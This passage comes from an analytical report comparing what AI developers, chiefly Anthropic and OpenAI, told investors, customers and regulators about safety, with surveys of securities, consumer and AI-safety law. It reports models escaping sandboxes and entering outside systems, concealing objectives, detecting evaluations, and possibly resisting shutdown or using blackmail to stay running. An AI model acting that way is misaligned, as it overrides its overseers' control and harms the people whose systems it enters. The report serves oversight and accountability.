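Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers more statements than Section 11 but is harder for investors to use. It forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling any security. The fraud provisions apply to both public and private companies, as *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) points out, so the rule covers pitch decks and private briefings. But investors who sue must show that the speaker intended to deceive them or was reckless about the truth, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused their loss.

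Shareholders can also sue for fraud over documents written for other readers. In 1998 a federal appeals court held that technical advertisements in medical journals could support a fraud claim by shareholders of the drugmaker Carter-Wallace, because analysts might use them to value the company. By the same reasoning, a system card that hid a serious danger could expose Anthropic to a shareholder suit. That risk grew when Anthropic listed its shares, because it now has many more shareholders who could sue.

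Courts usually dismiss legal claims based on vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the same appeals court rejected a suit over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance, even though regulators had found serious failings. A developer that writes "we take safety seriously" is similarly hard to sue. If it says its filter blocks 98% of requests for attack code when its own tests showed 80%, a court can check the claim. Readers can likewise give little weight to any statement that no evidence could contradict.

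Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders cannot win a private suit over a company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders fail to prove that the company knew it was false. This safe harbour excludes initial public offerings and covers only companies that already report to the SEC. Anthropic therefore could not use it for its prospectus but can use it for forecasts it makes as a listed company. OpenAI, which is still private, can't use it, though judges may still dismiss a suit over a forecast that came with specific warnings.

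A company going public therefore has good reason to keep forecasts out of its prospectus, even ones its executives repeat in interviews. If a chief executive predicts AGI within two years and the prospectus gives no date, the lawyers may have cut the prediction, so its absence is weak evidence that the company doubts it.

### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. They can sue over a half-truth, where the omission makes something the company did say misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. The shareholders in the case had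 complained that Macquarie, which owned a business that stored fuel oil, said nothing about a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel that threatened demand for its tanks.

Section 11 does punish pure omissions, as the Court noted, if a rule required the missing fact. Suppose a developer knows that its models broke out of a test environment, a material event that SEC rules require it to disclose. The company could be liable to buyers for leaving the event out of the prospectus, but not for leaving it out of an interview, unless the chief executive also said something like "our test environments are secure". An omission is therefore more informative in a prospectus than in an interview.

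Risk factors are prone to half-truths, because a company can warn that something *could* happen when it already has. Google discovered in March 2018 that a software fault in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told shareholders that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court in California allowed a shareholder suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled it for $350 million. The same court allowed a similar suit against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, without saying that it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that a risk factor describes only the future. The Supreme Court heard its appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

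Other courts have been more lenient. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), a federal appeals court in Ohio reasoned that investors read a risk factor as a warning about the future, not an account of the present. But a company based in California has to plan for the stricter rule. The Facebook and Alphabet rulings would have given Anthropic's lawyers a reason to insist that its prospectus mention the incidents that had already happened.

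### Why companies over-warn

Under these rules, a company faces more legal risk from leaving out a danger than from adding one. If it fails to mention a danger that later causes a loss, it may have to compensate every buyer. Hardly anyone will sue over a warning about something that never happens, because the warning didn't cost shareholders anything. Specific warnings also help the company defend the forecasts it makes after listing. The SEC has tried to discourage companies from adding so many warnings, and in 2020 it began requiring a short summary from those whose risk factors exceed 15 pages.

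Listing a danger in the risk factors is therefore poor evidence that a company's managers expect it. Specific admissions deserve more weight, and so do reassurances, because a false reassurance can create liability. But legal caution doesn't fully explain a list's length. SpaceX and Anthropic were both subject to Section 11, yet Anthropic's list took up more than twice as many pages.

Over-warning can also hurt a company later, because its warnings to one audience can become evidence of what it knew when another audience sues. In its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, California pointed out that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argued that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was foreseeable.

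### AI-washing cases

In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). Later cases involved larger sums, and two included criminal charges. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) found no SEC action focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September.

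| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' own data to pick investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty | SEC order, 2024 |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty | SEC order, 2024 |
| Presto Automation | Its own AI took drive-through orders without human order-takers | Another company had supplied the early technology, and most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine | SEC order, 2025 |
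| Nate | AI completed 93% to 97% of online purchases | Contract workers handled the vast majority | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, 2025 | Nisli |
| PGI Global | AI traded currencies and crypto assets | The platform did not exist | Founder sentenced to 20 years, February 2026 | Nisli |
| GenesisAI | It had a viable marketplace for AI models and a customer waitlist | The marketplace was never viable and there was no waitlist | Injunction; former chief executive to give up $50,000 plus interest and pay a $50,000 penalty, August 2026 | Legal 500 |
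| Cryptoaiml | AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It made no trades | Pending since September 2026 | Legal 500 |
| TSAI Pro | Investors could rent profitable AI trading bots | The bots did not exist | Pending since September 2026 | Legal 500 |

The Nate case shows how a startup can deceive investors who ask for a demonstration. According to the SEC, Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, had engineers secretly process orders by hand while investors watched, and told employees to hide how much the app relied on people. He raised more than $42 million between 2019 and 2022. A news report exposed the practice in June 2022, and the company failed to close its next funding round. This fits the theory of private pitches, in which a false claim survives until an outsider can check it against the facts.

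GenesisAI was a much smaller case. The AI startup had raised more than $5.3 million and was accused of the same misstatements about revenue, valuation and demand. It settled on the same date for just over $100,000, a small fine even relative to the money raised (Perera, 2026, *SEC, AI Startup Settle Action Over $5.3M Offering*).

None of the eight was a frontier developer, and most of the claims failed on a simple question of fact, such as whether the AI existed or whether people were doing its work. Proving that a developer with a powerful model had exaggerated how close it was to human ability would be much harder. The SEC may also have other priorities. According to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026), its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October 2026 that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose, and that where disclosures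 fall short "then enforcement will be present". The law firms that analysed his remarks expected the SEC to focus on spending, debt and circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products.

Private suits deal more closely with what real AI products can do. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) describes a June 2025 suit by shareholders of Tempus AI, a medical technology company, alleging that it had overstated both its AI capabilities and the value of its contracts. The number of suits like this more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But a complaint gives only one side's account, and many of these cases are dismissed, or settle without any finding.

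### Claims to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove intent. It brought more than a dozen AI-washing cases in 2025, according to Mondaq's *“Operation AI Comply” 2 Years Later* (2026), and many of its recent cases concern claims companies made to other businesses. The FTC can therefore act against a misleading launch post aimed at corporate buyers.

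The FTC has broad authority over deception, but its power to punish is weaker. A company that breaks the general ban on deception for the first time usually receives an order to stop. The FTC mostly seeks fines when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, and in 2025 those fines could reach $53,088 per violation.

State law can be more expensive. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets the state seek $2,500 per violation. A court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of this law and a companion law on advertising. A false safety claim that reached millions of ChatGPT users could therefore bring a larger penalty under this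 older consumer law than under new AI laws, which have million-dollar fines.

### Safety laws

California's SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). Because the ban isn't tied to a particular document, it appears to cover system cards, confidential filings, interviews and the catastrophic-risk passages of a prospectus.

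The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest belief is not enough if the developer ignored its own test results. While the bill was under discussion, the legislature added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Under the act, only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation depending on severity, so a smaller company that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing this penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and people harmed by a false statement can't sue under it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees can sue if they face retaliation for reporting dangers, and their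 reports could be important because few outsiders can see whether a safety claim is true.

A company with the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly described to investors takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The fine alone can hardly deter a developer that could profit from misleading. A public finding of dishonesty might deter it by damaging its reputation or giving shareholders grounds to sue.

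The wording of SB 53 also covers exaggeration. A developer that invented a catastrophic danger to win a favourable rule would have made a false statement about catastrophic risk, as would one that hid a real danger. In practice, the good-faith exception would protect most alarming forecasts, because experts disagree so widely about future AI that prosecutors would struggle to show a prediction was unreasonable.

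New York's RAISE Act will let the state's attorney general sue large developers for making false statements or failing to submit reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement.

Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the act, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The documents that can lead to these fines are confidential, so outsiders cannot see the statements to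 safety regulators that developers have the most reason to make accurate.

### The first allegations under SB 53

The first public test of SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards to prevent any such model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

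Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI read its framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the model's safety report had clarified it. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

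A court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised before it could decide whether OpenAI kept the promise. The dispute shows a weakness in the law. Developers write their own frameworks and can be fined for breaking them, so they have an incentive to promise less or to make their promises less clear. It also counts in OpenAI's favour that, when it released the model, it told readers in the safety report which interpretation it was using.

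The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no SB 53 penalty over the release was publicly known by late November. In September the Midas Project made another allegation, this time about GPT-6 Astra. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments, including on loss of control, that it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

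SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's most serious known incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The result resembles the Supreme Court's ruling in *Macquarie*. A developer with no duty to report an incident can stay silent, but may break the law if it makes misleading statements about it.

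### State and federal inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those statutes and not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

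The complaint also relies on OpenAI's private disclosure to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state is using this private account to challenge OpenAI's public one, which could make developers less willing to answer regulators frankly. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

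OpenAI told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. It also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the suit's claims.

Other states have focused on ChatGPT's users. Florida sued first, alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and it also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about the chatbot's safety and exposing children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*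 (2026). OpenAI said it had introduced protections for young users and would keep improving them. According to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, Iowa and Nebraska also cited the Hugging Face hack, and Arkansas asked its court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards.

The FTC confirmed a broader investigation on 30 September. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported the next day that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Its staff could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their engineers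 knew.

### What developers tell lawmakers

Lobbying carries the least legal risk. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) the Supreme Court has shielded lobbying campaigns from antitrust suits even when they are deceptive. A federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully to the government about something material, punishable by up to five years in prison, but for Congress it covers only administrative matters and formal investigations. Witnesses who lie under oath also risk a perjury charge. An executive who privately overstates a danger to a senator while arguing for a bill is therefore unlikely to face any penalty.

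A public statement is riskier, because investors can read it too. If the chief executive of a listed company told lawmakers in an open letter that the company's safeguards worked, knowing they didn't, shareholders who relied on the letter could try to sue under Rule 10b-5.

| Channel | Rule | Maximum penalty | State of mind required | Who may sue or prosecute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Section 11 | Buyers' losses, up to the offering price | None for the company; others can plead reasonable care | Buyers of the shares |
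| Any statement to investors | Rule 10b-5 | Investors' losses, SEC penalties, up to 20 years in prison | Intent or recklessness; wilfulness for a crime | Investors, SEC, Justice Department |
| Marketing to customers | FTC Act | Order to stop; $53,088 per violation of an order or certain rules (2025 rate) | None for a finding of deception | FTC |
| Marketing and public statements in California | Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and repayment | None | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money, but not for penalties |
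| Statements on catastrophic risk in California | SB 53 | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None stated; good faith is a defence if the statement was reasonable | Attorney general |
| Safety documents in New York, from 2027 | RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Modelled on California's test | Attorney general |
| Information for the EU's AI Office | AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence | European Commission |
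| Lobbying and testimony | Federal false-statement and perjury laws, where they apply | Five years in prison | Knowing and wilful | Justice Department |

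## What did Anthropic tell investors, and what did its safety reports say?

Anthropic published its prospectus and three of its system cards within about ten weeks, so readers can compare what it told different audiences about closely related models. Its lawyers had more reason to check the prospectus closely, because a false statement there could cost the company far more. However, the system cards contain far more test results.

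The cards cover several models. Claude Fable is open to all customers and blocks many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards and is available to approved organisations. Claude Opus is a separate line of models.

| Date (2026) | Document or event |
|---|---|
| August | Risk Report on Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased |
| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
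| September | System card for Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Public prospectus |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus with results up to September |
| 5 November | Outside assessment of Anthropic's research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models |
| 9 November | Launch post and system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus with a price range; meetings with investors begin |
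| 19 November | Trading begins |

### Catastrophic harm

Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI built or run without enough safeguards. Mint reported that the danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised such systems, or if the systems replicated or had a high degree of autonomy. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization".

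Eight weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The rating had been "very low" when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, and it stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on several claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without detection. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout its behaviour. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining problems, but calls a successful defence against severe, unnoticed misalignment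 only "somewhat likely".

"Low" is therefore a judgement of residual risk for particular models in 2026. The warning to investors is broader and has no date, so both statements could be true.

Neither statement gives a probability, although Anthropic's leaders have given one elsewhere. Nolan noted that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the decade, according to The State of AI, a little-known news site. He was supporting a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

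These estimates don't contradict a "low" rating for one current model, because they cover every developer's models, including ones that don't exist yet. But an investor could read the prospectus's phrase "could pose existential risks" as a one in a million chance or a one in ten chance, and at least two senior people at the company thought it was closer to one in ten. As with other forecasts, the absence of these estimates from the prospectus doesn't show that Anthropic wanted to hide them.

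### Automated AI research

Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI with less and less human work. He also took Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

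In September Anthropic had published an index of its own research automation. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic made more modest claims in the Mythos 5.1 system card, published the same month. It wrote that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and was speeding up research in line with existing trends. The index and the card can both be right, since a model might lead many routine tasks and still be unable to do what a good researcher does. But an investor who saw only the index and a regulator who saw only the card would probably have different ideas of how close Anthropic was to automating its research.

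The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found that, over the same period, Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, based on a combined benchmark score. A company could truthfully cite the productivity figure to impress investors and the benchmark figure to calm a regulator.

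Anthropic's safety policy calls for a new risk assessment if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR later estimated that the pace had nearly doubled, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If only that part counts towards the threshold, and the contributions add together, the relevant figure is about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

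Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz quoted her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic decided in its November system card that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the threshold, and Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had revised the threshold in August, so anyone comparing its cards over time has to check which version each one used.

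Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence affected. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

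Anthropic amended its filing to tell investors that its internal assessments showed it might soon reach a dramatic acceleration, according to Inc. Russia. It said that it had not found any model to be over that threshold and was still studying the data. It also disclosed that it had failed to recognise jumps in some models' capabilities until it had finished developing them.

The amended filing and the November card are therefore consistent about the threshold. The disagreement is between Anthropic and outside critics, over whether the company has interpreted its own evidence correctly. Comparing its statements to investors with its safety reports would not have revealed that dispute. Securities law also gave Anthropic a reason to amend the filing, because once its staff thought a dramatic acceleration might be near, leaving that out of the prospectus would have been a legal risk.

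### Can Anthropic still measure alignment?

The reliability of a "low" rating depends on the tests behind it. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. According to Nolan, the company said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also warned that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, since its models now do some of that research.

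A test can fail if the model notices it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The company also checked whether models suspected they were being tested without saying so. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal workings reviewed transcripts of its safety tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collected the results. The table shows them beside the results of a separate test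 of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely.

| Model | Transcripts where awareness of a test affected a choice | Scenarios where the model used files or credentials outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Not given | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 32% | Not given |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Not given | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

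The sandbox test had more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model had to escape to complete most of the tasks. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but a sceptic could suspect that newer models behave well because they detect that they are being watched.

The table gives some reason to doubt that this explains most of the fall. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox more than six times as often. This is only a rough check, because the two columns come from different tests. A better check would measure how a model's behaviour changes when it believes a test is real. Cheema criticised Anthropic for saying little or nothing about the size or direction of that effect.

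Anthropic's warning to investors is much closer to the caveats in its safety reports than to their headline rating. The August Risk Report lists limits of its argument, including that models might recognise tests more often and have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believed. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" because it also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing. The prospectus appears to conflict with the rating when the rating is read alone, but the full report mostly resolves that conflict.

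The main difference is that the prospectus describes losing the ability to measure as something that "may" happen, while Anthropic said in November that prediction had already become harder. A shareholder could compare this with the Facebook case, in which the company described a known problem as a future risk. Anthropic has a better defence than Facebook did, because it told investors that models had already become better at evading safety techniques.

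### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic warned investors that people could use its models to develop weapons. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It also reported that misuse in biology could cause even greater harm than past AI-assisted cyberattacks.

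The system cards are more specific because Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

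Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, teams used the model on hard research problems, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. On that problem, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the results, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

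Mowshowitz agreed that the results fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but he wanted Anthropic to say what result would have met it. Without that, readers can see that the numbers are rising but not how close they are to the threshold.

The accounts match here. The thresholds measure inherent risk, meaning what a model can do, and the prospectus adds that the safeguards meant to contain that risk could fail. The system card reports that the model can already help with known weapons, so a shareholder who read it would learn more about the danger than one who read only the prospectus.

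Anthropic gave customers a more reassuring account of the safeguards. It said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that its safeguards were just as robust. Both claims could be true if the company had become better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones. But every audience wants to hear that, so the claim needs an outside test.

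### Intrusions by Anthropic's own models

Anthropic's statements to investors and its safety reports agree most closely on the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026. The prospectus mentions recent cybersecurity incidents, and the Mythos 5.1 system card cites "recent incident disclosures" as the reason for raising Anthropic's estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

The incidents therefore visibly affected the safety assessment, even though California may not have required Anthropic to report them. But they are an easy test of the company's honesty because they were already public. Leaving them out of either document would have invited criticism and, in the case of the prospectus, a lawsuit. An incident known only to Anthropic and a regulator would be a harder test, but outsiders can't apply it while California keeps such reports confidential.

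Two accounts of a "cyber incident" may also concern different kinds of events. The prospectus describes another case, from September 2025, in which Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 targets. People misused the model in that case, whereas in the July cases the models themselves entered systems they should not have. Better checks on customers might prevent misuse, but they would not prevent incidents like those in July.

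### How much does legal caution explain?

Risk factors fill about 28% of Anthropic's prospectus and at most 15% of SpaceX's, although both companies faced the same liability for leaving something out. Much of the difference could be unrelated to dangerous AI. Anthropic had about $900.9 billion of commitments for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range*. It also relies on a few large customers, on chips made in Taiwan and on cloud companies that sell rival models. It warned of local opposition to data centres and of its dispute with the Pentagon. The 28% covers all of these risks as well as the possibility of human extinction, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic wrote about dangerous AI.

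Legal caution could even explain the warning about extinction. Anthropic's leaders had publicly discussed that danger for years. If the prospectus had left it out, shareholders could later have used those statements to show that the company knew about the danger. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, told the Associated Press that companies going public have to show "very clearly" what risks investors face.

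Caution is a weaker explanation for some of the details. A general warning about misbehaving models would have been standard, but Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives. It also warned that the cost of an AI catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover. These details are evidence of the company's actual position, so they deserve more weight than the length of the list.

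### Played down or extraordinary?

Nolan called the warnings perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." He said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger. He wrote that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem, and understated how much it would give up for safety. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

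The two sides are judging the filing against different standards. It is extraordinary for a prospectus, but restrained compared with what Anthropic's leaders say about extinction. Mowshowitz's point about the passive voice also holds for the best-known sentence, in which Anthropic describes systems being misused or weaponised without naming who would do it or who built them. The point holds less well for loss of control, where Anthropic wrote that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that misaligned models inside the company could end up "operating outside of our intended controls".

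Anthropic's promises to slow down are harder to reconcile than its descriptions of danger. In September Amodei called on AI companies to pace their progress so that safety measures could catch up. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. On the day trading began, Amodei made what sounded like an unconditional promise. "We will pace the training and deployment of AI systems," he wrote, for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would remain under human control. He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

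The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant only that Anthropic would hold back a model it thought unsafe, and the prospectus meant that it would not slow down alone for the sake of the industry. But if a rival released a stronger model while Anthropic was still testing its own, the statements would lead a shareholder to expect different things. A regulator could ask Anthropic which one would apply in that case.

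Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. On 10 November, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the highest earlier estimates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, put this in the context of a sell-off in AI stocks. The company sold its shares at $83, above the range, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

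Those investors had also just seen Anthropic's announcement of its new models to customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the day before the investor meetings began, said that the models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Nobody can tell how much the warnings or the launch affected the share price.

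The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus may well be sincere, but the company's willingness to print them is not strong evidence that they are. A warning is most believable when giving it harms the speaker, and there is little sign that these harmed Anthropic much. Investors had heard them for years, and the company's reputation for taking danger seriously helps it win business customers.

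## What have OpenAI, SpaceX, Google and Meta told their different audiences?

Anthropic's prospectus and system cards appeared within weeks of each other and covered closely related models. The record for the other large developers is less complete. OpenAI publishes detailed safety reports but has no prospectus. SpaceX has a prospectus, but it covers rockets and satellites as well as AI. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising. For these companies, readers often have to compare statements made months apart about different models.

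### OpenAI and regulation

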